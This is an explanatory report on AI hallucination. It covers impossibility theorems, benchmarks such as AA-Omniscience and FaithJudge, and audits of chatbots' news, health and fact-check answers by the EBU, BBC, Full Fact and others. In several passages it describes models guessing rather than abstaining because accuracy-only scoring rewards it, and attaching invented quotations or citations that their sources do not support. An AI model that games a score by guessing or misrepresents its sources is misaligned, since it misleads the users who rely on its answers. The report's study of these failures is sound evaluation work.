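Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, and they give a very simple system as an example. It has a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates.

Answering "I don't know" counts as hallucination under Xu and colleagues' definition, because it is not the output that f gives. They concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but maintain that one that answers any questions outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". This doesn't mean that the model will hallucinate in our world. For example, a calculator that gives 11 for "3 + 8" is wrong in a formal world where the correct output is 12, but it is right in ours. Xu and colleagues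 also say that their theorem about individual models doesn't apply to systems that draw on outside knowledge, such as a database.

A lookup table with a calculator would make a poor assistant, so a better question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) proves a limit for systems that always reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" in finite time. Only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a hallucination.

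A standard example shows why there is a limit. A system is asked whether a program prints "yes" when it receives its own code as input. The program prints either "yes" or "no" if it finishes. Suppose the system is never wrong and abstains only when the program would never finish. Someone can then write a program D that asks the system this question about whatever code D receives. D prints "no" if the system says "yes", and prints "yes" if the system says "no" or abstains.

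D can be given its own code as input. D always finishes, so the system has to answer correctly what D prints, but D does the opposite of whatever the system answers. The supposed system therefore can't exist. A system that is never wrong has to abstain when asked about D, even though the correct answer is "yes".

Imamura applies the same reasoning to mathematics. No program that always finishes can output "yes" for every statement provable in ordinary arithmetic and "no" for every statement refutable in it. A program could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time, but the search would never end for a statement that has neither. This limit doesn't apply to some simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

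As Imamura acknowledges, this follows directly from classical results, and it doesn't show how often real systems hallucinate. It also doesn't apply to any finite set of questions, because a large enough table could contain all the answers. The capitals of all countries and the birthdays of everyone now alive are finite sets, so uncomputability isn't why chatbots get them wrong.

### Never being wrong and leaving nothing out

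Another group of theorems concerns whether a model can avoid falsehoods and still produce everything that is true. The setting comes from *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024). A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, which one can think of as the true statements. The model is given a list of candidate languages, but not which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and has to produce new ones. It gets no feedback on whether its own statements are true. A hallucination is a statement outside the real language.

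A made-up language, simplified from an example in their paper, illustrates the problem. Every statement in it has the form "The lift stops at floor n", with negative numbers for basements. The tower has no top floor, and the lift either stops at every floor from some lowest floor up, or has no lowest floor and stops everywhere.

Avoiding falsehoods is easy here. Once the model has seen "The lift stops at floor 3", it can say the same of floors 4, 5, 6 and so on forever without making a mistake. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that something similar is possible for every list of candidates, even an infinite one. The model may say false things at first, but eventually everything it says is true. Their method uses narrower and narrower candidates, so the model may end up stating only a small part of the truth, such as which upper floors the lift stops at.

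Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, add a requirement they call breadth. The model must eventually be able to produce every true statement it hasn't seen, as well as no false ones. In the tower, no model can do this:

1. Show the model floors 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The lowest floor may be 0, so at some point the model has to settle on exactly the floors from 0 up. If it never does, it fails in the tower whose lowest floor is 0.
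2. As soon as it settles, show it floor −1 and then continue upwards. It now has to settle on the floors from −1 up.
3. Do the same with −2, −3 and every floor below.

By the end, the model has been shown every floor, so the lift has no lowest floor. But the model repeatedly settled on a range that had one, each time leaving out infinitely many true statements about the basements. If it had included those statements earlier, it would have been hallucinating in one of the other towers.

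Kalavasis and colleagues extend this result to every list of candidate languages where a learner can't identify the real one from true examples alone. Results from the 1960s onwards show that most interesting lists are of this kind. The extension holds because anyone with a model that had both properties could identify the language by checking which strings the model can produce. The theorem covers all models that write one token at a time, even when the examples are random samples rather than chosen by an opponent.

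Breadth in this sense, the ability to state every truth, is far more than a user needs. But the theorem also holds for several slightly weaker requirements. Kalavasis and colleagues show that even a model allowed to miss finitely many true statements fails, provided that its range of outputs eventually stops changing. According to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), the conflict persists under all the formal definitions of breadth in earlier work.

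The results are more encouraging when partial coverage is measured. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, report their earlier result that a model can eventually stop making errors and still cover half of the language, counted along a ranked list of its strings. That is as much as a model could guarantee even if it knew the language from the start, because the opponent reveals one string for every string the model produces.

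Their new results, from November 2026, concern coverage within each region of the language, such as a topic or a style. For some lists of candidate languages, a model that eventually makes no errors must produce almost nothing from arbitrarily large regions. When strings differ along two or more dimensions, the best possible coverage of one candidate language may require worse coverage of another, so a developer would have to choose which to favour. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) instead considers tolerating some errors to gain breadth, and concludes that hallucination can be minimised but not eliminated.

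All these results assume that the model is given only true statements. If it is also given false ones, labelled as false, it can handle the tower by treating the lift as stopping at every floor until it is given a floor where the lift doesn't stop, and then looking for the lowest floor. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with such examples a model can achieve both validity and breadth for every list of candidates. They see this as a theoretical argument for post-training with human feedback, which trains a model on what not to output.

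### When every new statement is a guess

Das and Srivastava, in *Innovation* (May 2026), asked whether a model in the setting of Kalai and Vempala's 2024 paper could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. In this setting, innovation and hallucination nearly coincide.

One direction is immediate. All the training statements are true by assumption, so any false statement must be new. The other direction needs two more assumptions: at most K of the plausible statements are true, and, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If there are |U| unseen statements, each has a chance of at most K/|U| of being true. A model that can produce even one of them therefore hallucinates with a probability of at least

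1 − K/|U|

With at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, that is 99.9%. Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. Let g(U) be the probability that the model gives to unseen statements and g(H) the probability that it gives to false ones. For any δ between K/|U| and 1, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

For the same numbers and δ = 0.05, at least 98% of the probability on unseen statements is on false ones. A model that generates an unseen statement 10% of the time would therefore generate a false one at least 9.8% of the time. Giving up calibration helps only if the model stops generating unseen statements, as a model that recites its training text does.

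The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Like the singleton bound, this assumption fits strangers' birthdays but not sums, which a model can work out without having seen them. Das and Srivastava allow some unseen statements to be likelier than others, but this weakens the guarantee. In the example above, it disappears entirely if some unseen statements may be 1,000 times as likely to be true as the average one.

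Their experiments used simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, so they don't test the result on modern models. The share of generated text that was new closely tracked the share that judges rejected, but the judges decided whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true.

### What a user may infer

The theorems answer at least three different questions: whether some error must exist, how often errors occur, and how useful a system can be without making any.

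| Result | Question | What a user may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Must some error exist? | No single model can be right in every conceivable world. This is no reason to doubt a particular answer. |
| Halting problem, in Mohsin and colleagues | Must some error exist? | A model that always says whether a program will stop is sometimes wrong. |
| Suzuki and colleagues | How often do errors occur? | Unavoidable errors may be too rare to notice, but nothing guarantees that they are in a real product. |
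| Lookup table and calculator | Can a system avoid all falsehoods? | Yes, if it declines nearly everything. |
| Imamura | How much can a system answer if it is never wrong? | In parts of mathematics and computing, it must decline some questions that have answers. |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Can a system be error-free and complete? | Not in general, if it learns only from true examples. |
| Das and Srivastava | How often are new statements false? | A specific claim that follows no pattern, and that the model never saw, is almost certainly false. |

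None of these results determines how often a given product is wrong, so someone has to test it to find out. Xu and colleagues' theorem is equally consistent with a chatbot that is wrong once in a billion answers and one that is wrong half the time. Das and Srivastava's bound does produce a rate, but calculating it requires knowing how much probability a model gives to unseen statements, which users of commercial products can't check without the training data.

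## How much do current models differ?

Current models differ widely in how often they are wrong and in what they do when they don't know the answer. The clearest evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. These fall into six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 case in the Arkansas Supreme Court. (It was Faulkner County.)

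Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. An automated system using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

The prompt names the topic, asks for the answer alone and adds that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong, while "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The main result is a net score:

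net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

A wrong answer subtracts one point, which makes the correctness threshold 50%, but the prompt doesn't state this penalty. A program that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first results.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, drops questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, which is why most models score lower on it. Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original questions and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points, so developers don't seem to have gained much from seeing the public ones.

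### Three error rates from one set of answers

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting led the results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of its answers correct and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The remaining 9% were partial answers or abstentions. These numbers produce three different error rates:

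| Error rate | Calculation | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Benchmark hallucination rate | 12 / 21 | 57% |
| Error rate among answers | 12 / 91 | 13% |

(The last row treats the remaining 9% as abstentions. If they were all partial answers and counted as answers, the rate would be 12%.)

A user who has just received an answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong, because the model has already replied. The share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is more useful to someone who runs thousands of questions through it and wants to know how many false answers to expect.

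The benchmark hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or an admission that it doesn't know, in the remaining cases. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that model, which means that 91% of the responses that weren't correct were wrong answers, not that 91% of all its answers were false.

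Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting, had the lowest benchmark hallucination rate, about 4%. Their accuracy can't have been higher than about 65%. If a model gets a share A of the questions right and has a rate of 4%, its net score is

100 × (A − 0.04 × (1 − A))

The three best net scores all belonged to versions of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of the three was 64. The two Gemini models therefore scored no higher than 64, which means that A can't exceed about 0.65 for either of them. Each left at least a third of the questions without a full answer.

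How far to trust the answers they did give depends on where below that ceiling their accuracy lies:

| Accuracy, if the benchmark rate is 4% | Wrong among all questions | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 6% |
| 21% | 3.2% | 13% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 26% |

If these models get more than about 21% of the questions right, as seems likely for leading models, their answers are more reliable than Fable's. Fable still answers many more questions correctly, so neither approach is better for every purpose. If each error cost nine points instead of one, Fable's score would be 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than declining every question. A Gemini model would score above zero at that penalty as long as its accuracy was above about 27%. (This only rescores the existing answers. A model told about the higher penalty might abstain more.)

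LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, at 8%. A small model can store few facts, so it can't answer most hard questions correctly, but it can still get a low rate by declining nearly all of them. Suppose such a model got 5% of the questions right. With a rate of 8%, it would get 8% of the remaining questions wrong, or 7.6% of the total, so about 60% of its answers would be false.

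### What changed in a year

*AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, November 2025) reported in its first results that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. The highest net score was 4.8. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and benchmark rates, again leaving out partial answers.

| Model | Correct | Benchmark hallucination rate | Wrong among all questions | Error rate among answers |
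|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest benchmark hallucination rate of all the models in 2025, yet its answers were the least reliable of the five in the table. It declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but it answered so few correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its correct ones.

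The best net score rose from 4.8 to 67, even though version 1.1 is harder. Comparing Claude 4.1 Opus with Fable 5.2 suggests that most of this progress came from greater knowledge. The error rate among answers fell from 46% to 13%, but the benchmark hallucination rate was higher for the newer model. Fable fails to answer correctly on far fewer questions, but when it fails, it is at least as likely as Opus to give a wrong answer rather than decline. The questions it still fails may also be harder to recognise as beyond its knowledge, so the two models' hallucination rates aren't strictly comparable.

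Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the test appeared, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a benchmark hallucination rate of 88%, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits the experiment in *Nature*, in which Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever declined to answer a question. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on another set of closed-book questions.

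These two results are compatible. If a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 60% while its benchmark rate stays at 88%, its wrong answers fall from 53% of all questions to 35%, a reduction of a third. The model makes fewer errors because it can answer more questions correctly, but it is just as unlikely as before to decline the questions it can't.

About a year later, two Gemini 4 models had a rate of 4%. The scores don't show how Google achieved this, but a change this large probably comes more from a decision about post-training than from anything the models learned in pretraining. A single company's models moved from one end of the scale to the other, which is some of the best evidence that models can hallucinate for the same reason but at different rates.

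Some of the incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticised have changed too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 among the nine tests that make up the company's main ranking of models, so a wrong answer can now lower a model's score in that ranking. The company's legal test also gives no credit for work that meets every point of the grading rubric but contains a serious hallucination. It is too early to say how much these changes have influenced developers.

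### Do larger or more accurate models hallucinate less?

Larger models have more factual knowledge. Jackson and colleagues found a clear association between parameter count and accuracy among models with published weights. This is what we would expect if, as Guo and Li argue, memory limits how many facts a model can recall.

But larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates on the benchmark. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger models in the Kimi K2 family, mainly because its hallucination rate was only 51%. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with about nine billion parameters, also beat models of similar or greater size.

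Higher accuracy also did not guarantee fewer false statements. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 (high) gave more correct answers than Claude 4.1 Opus but also many more wrong ones. In the 2026 results, the most accurate model guessed far more readily than the two Gemini models. A more accurate model has fewer questions left to guess on, but how often it guesses on those depends on how its developer trained it. General ability is an equally poor guide. Jackson and colleagues found that some models with strong scores on a broad set of tests, such as Minimax M2, did badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed often.

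The best model also depended on the subject. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Someone who mostly asked medical questions therefore had good reason to choose a model other than the overall winner.

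### Summarising a supplied text

Knowing many facts is a different skill from sticking to a document. Vectara, an AI company, runs a leaderboard that measures faithfulness. Each model summarises articles from a private collection, and an automatic judge checks each summary for intrinsic hallucinations, where the summary is inconsistent with its article. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers this leaderboard and AA-Omniscience under the same heading, "Factuality and Truthfulness", which could lead readers to compare their results directly despite this difference.

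According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Vectara and several universities, models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text they have in front of them. The original judge was a program called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. The researchers also developed another judge, FaithJudge, a language model that receives examples of summaries with their errors marked. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives these rates, among others:

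| Model | Hallucination rate with FaithJudge |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| Grok 3 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 20.7% |

These models are old by now, but they show how widely rates can differ, with the highest more than three times the lowest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well here with a rate below 7%, yet its hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience benchmark was 88%. A model can be fairly faithful to a document it is given and still guess when it has to answer from memory.

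The choice of judge also affects the rate. Suppose that 5% of a model's summaries really contain a hallucination, and that the judge catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the faithful summaries. The reported rate would be

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13.5%

Most of the flagged summaries would then be faithful. A stricter judge could raise every model's rate even if no model changed, and one that misses different errors could change their ranking. Vectara has since made the test harder, with a new collection of articles intended to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's rate on the old collection therefore can't be fairly compared with a newer model's rate on the new one.

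### Answers that change from day to day

The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on questions closer to those the public asks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then assessed several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

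The assessors used five criteria. Factuality is whether the claims are accurate, and timeliness is whether they are up to date. Transparency covers sources and uncertainty. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. Civic responsibility includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or failed to account for a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the same answer may be correct for a user in England and wrong for one in Scotland.

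In a few cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Randomness in a chatbot's choice of words may explain some of this, as may product updates that users don't notice or web searches that return different pages. Whatever the cause, a correct answer on Monday doesn't prove that the chatbot would have been right on Sunday.

A benchmark score may not show this kind of variation. When Jackson and colleagues repeated AA-Omniscience ten times with a sample of models, the overall scores hardly changed. But a total over thousands of questions can stay the same while individual answers switch between right and wrong, as long as the switches roughly cancel out. Full Fact's approach of asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks is better at finding such changes, but it covers far fewer questions.

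The Open Data Institute found a similar problem when it tested 11 models on questions about UK public services. Small models were competitive with large ones, but the answers varied so much that the models were hard to rely on. This is consistent with the AA-Omniscience results on size. Guidance on common public services is probably much easier to learn than the details of a 1963 court case, so a small model may know enough to do well.

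### Why published rates don't transfer to a user's own questions

Rates of 7% for summaries, 13% for expert questions and 57% of non-correct responses can't be compared directly, because each is a share of something different. Google DeepMind avoids part of this problem in its FACTS benchmark by reporting separate scores for answers drawn from memory, web search and supplied documents, and for answers about images. When it released the results in December 2025, no model had reached 70% overall accuracy, and scores were generally lowest on images.

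Even a rate with the right denominator depends on which questions people ask. Suppose a model gets 1% of common facts wrong and 30% of obscure ones. If 5% of one user's questions are about obscure facts, the model will be wrong about 2.5% of the time for that user. If half of another user's questions are, it will be wrong 15.5% of the time, so no single published rate could be right for both users.

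AA-Omniscience probably overstates how often a leading model gets everyday questions wrong, because its questions are deliberately hard. But it could understate the risk for some users. All its questions are in English and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries, so its results are little guide to how well a model would answer questions about Indonesian tax law, for example. Its prompt also encourages models to admit when they don't know the answer, and few users add such an instruction.

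The product people use may also differ from the model that was tested. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that in an earlier trial by Full Fact, models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. The researchers couldn't tell which versions people were using in the apps, so they accessed the models through interfaces for software developers and tried three versions of Gemini. When they contacted Google, it replied that the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims. Both results could be accurate, since an app may use another version, add its own instructions or search the web before answering.

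## Do web search and cited sources solve the problem?

Web search makes chatbots considerably more accurate, but it doesn't solve the problem. A model that searches no longer depends only on what it learned in training. It still has to choose among the pages it finds, interpret them and write an answer, and it can make mistakes at each step. Its citations can also be wrong, because the model generates them along with the rest of the text.

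### From a question to a cited answer

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software fetches documents and adds their text to the prompt, and the model predicts an answer from both the question and the documents. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of which pages AI search systems cite, includes the instructions for a replica of such a system, and these show the usual steps. Most of the errors described below are reported in the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which journalists at public broadcasters checked chatbots' answers about the news.

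1. The model writes a search query. The replica has to search at least once and try a better query if the results are insufficient. Even so, a search may find nothing useful. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website and concluded that, according to the website, he had not.
2. The system chooses pages from the results. Some may be outdated, satirical or unreliable. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.
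3. The model reads the pages and may misinterpret them. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.
4. The model writes the answer and may add claims that aren't on any of the pages. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the Tagesschau page it cited contains no such description.
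5. The model attaches citations. In the replica, every page has an identifier, and the model must put one after each factual sentence. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced some links to pages that don't exist.

A developer can prevent invented links by making the software reject any identifier that doesn't belong to a retrieved page. Ensuring that a real page supports the sentence that cites it is much harder. Requiring a citation for every factual sentence may even lead a model to attach citations that don't support the text. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the news study, called such references "ceremonial citations".

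The links in an answer also don't show everything the system read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) refers to earlier work showing that the pages a chatbot visits differ from those it cites, so a reader can't always trace where a claim came from.

### How much search reduces errors

On short questions with a single answer, search removes most errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right. About 3% of the test's questions or answers are probably faulty, so little room for improvement remains. In the *Nature* experiment, GPT-5 at its default settings got only about 49% right, although the two tests may have differed in more than the use of search.

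Fan and colleagues built a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions. The model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge then looks for the source and reads it, including the full text of PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. (For programming questions, the judge looks for invented software packages and functions instead.)

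Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. This is some of the best evidence on the effect of search, because it compares the same model on the same questions. GPT-5.2-thinking with search also had a rate of about 30%.

The judge caught one model citing the paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge." The paper exists, but it describes a test limited to questions whose answers do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper was real would have missed the mistake. Fan and colleagues found that errors of this kind remained common even with search.

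The 30% doesn't measure how often everyday answers are false, because the questions are deliberately hard, errors in early replies carry over into later ones, and a claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of search. A model without search has to cite references from memory, so some of the 60% probably reflects bad references for true claims.

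Retrieved documents also help only if the model can use them. Before further training, the small Llama model in Wei and colleagues' study hallucinated about as often with retrieved documents as without them.

### Rare facts and failed searches

Search should help most with the facts that pretraining handles worst. A little-known person's birthday may be missing from the training text, or the model may not have stored it exactly. A search engine can find the date if just one page gives it. In the invented town with 200 missing birthdays, a model that could consult an online register of births would not need to guess. Search also addresses the memory limit that Guo and Li describe, because a model that can look up an ISBN doesn't have to store all its digits.

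Search helps less when only one page mentions a fact, because there is no second page to check it against, and the page may be about someone else with the same name. Kalai and colleagues point out that search may also not help with errors such as miscounting letters, where the model already has the information it needs.

The incentive to guess remains whenever a search fails. Suppose a model finds the answers to 80% of a test's questions by searching and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on the others, its accuracy is 80% and it makes no errors. If it guesses, its accuracy rises to 82%, but it gives false answers to 18% of the questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer the model that guesses.

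Chatbots declined fewer questions as they gained web search. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests how chatbots respond to false claims in the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that leading chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while the rate at which they repeated false claims nearly doubled, to 35%. NewsGuard attributes this to search. It says the chatbots used to mention the date their training data ended or decline sensitive topics, and now they draw on unreliable websites, some of which propagandists set up for the purpose. The products changed in other ways that year, so the figures don't prove that search was the cause.

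### News answers from four assistants

The study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC is the largest of these audits of news answers. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, in 14 languages. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and added opinion. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, says the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

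| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% counts answers with any significant issue, including missing context or the lack of a usable link, so it is not a hallucination rate. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and the rates for the four assistants were similar, at 18–22%. Gemini therefore stood out for poor sourcing rather than inaccuracy. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources, such as writing "according to CBC News" above a list of links that didn't include CBC. The EBU and BBC suggest that asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster may have prompted this wording, so ordinary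 users may see less of it.

Direct quotations were also unreliable, with significant problems in 12% of the 1,053 answers that included them. One Perplexity answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham contained three faulty quotations, two apparently invented and one with altered wording.

The questions that caused the most trouble were about widely reported facts. 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A model answering from memory benefits when many documents repeat the same fact. But when a death toll rises for weeks, many pages give different figures, and the model has to work out which is the latest. Copilot failed at a simpler version of this task when it named Francis as the current pope and said in the same answer that he had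 died in April.

In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the later round, even though the first round used paid versions of some products. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, which included extra ones that individual broadcasters added.

In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still using the October 2025 figures when it called for new AI rules in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures describe products that have since changed a great deal. ChatGPT, for example, was running on GPT-4o when it was tested.

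### Claims that nobody has checked yet

A search can only find what someone has already published. This is a particular problem with new rumours, because the first pages about a fake picture are often the posts that spread it. Full Fact's tests, published in August 2026, show what happens before and after a reliable page appears.

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were investigating and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, shortly before publishing their article and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some errors involved several models at once. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated.

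Most errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake image of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. All three corrected themselves after Full Fact published its article. In other cases the chatbots cited Full Fact's article when they answered correctly, so at least some of them were searching the web. But two Gemini models kept describing an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

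Search can also lead a model to false stories. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but it added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

These results fit the idea that a chatbot with search is only as reliable as the pages available, but they don't prove that Full Fact's articles caused the corrections. Other reliable pages may have appeared in the meantime, and Full Fact found in a separate benchmark that some answers change from day to day anyway. OpenAI objected that the tests didn't use the ordinary ChatGPT product and that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. The second objection matters because a model that can't open a link has little basis for judging the image or video.

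### Does the cited page support the sentence?

Legal research tools were an early test of whether retrieval could end hallucination, and some vendors advertised their citations as "hallucination-free". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues; preprint 2024, journal version 2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Fan and colleagues reused 200 of the legal questions in 2026, but they tested general-purpose models and counted individual claims, so their results don't show whether the specialist tools have improved.

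A more recent audit examined a far more widely used product, Google's AI Overviews, which are the AI-written summaries above the ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and used a program to compare each cited statement with the pages cited for it. They estimate that the pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

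One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages included it.

The 56.7% estimate includes a correction for the program's mistakes. The researchers checked 100 statements by hand and agreed with the program on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, they found support that the program had missed. Because the correction is based on only 100 statements, the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

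Other audits found quite different rates. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, describes an audit that classified about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three AI models on unsolved biomedical research questions and checked 4,649 citations to real publications. An AI judge rated 37.4% of them as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as the wrong paper. A second judge rated 10.6% as the wrong paper. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

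The differences probably reflect the subject and the strictness of the judge as well as the products. The *OpenBioRQ* figures could yield a failure rate of 16% or 63%, depending on how an audit counts partial support. Automated checks can also be badly wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced, but a re-examination showed that this result didn't hold. The same paper describes invented references as recombinations of parts of real ones, which helps to explain why they look convincing.

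### What a citation changes for the reader

A citation lets a reader who doubts a claim check it against a particular page, without first having to find a reliable source. Checking shows whether the page supports the claim, but the page itself may be wrong.

Agnoli and colleagues also used an AI grader to score the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, and overviews that were better supported by their cited pages were no more accurate. Support and accuracy can differ because a poor page may support a false statement, or a true statement may carry the wrong link. The overviews also cited commercial health publishers more often than Google's top five ordinary results did, and academic and government sites less often.

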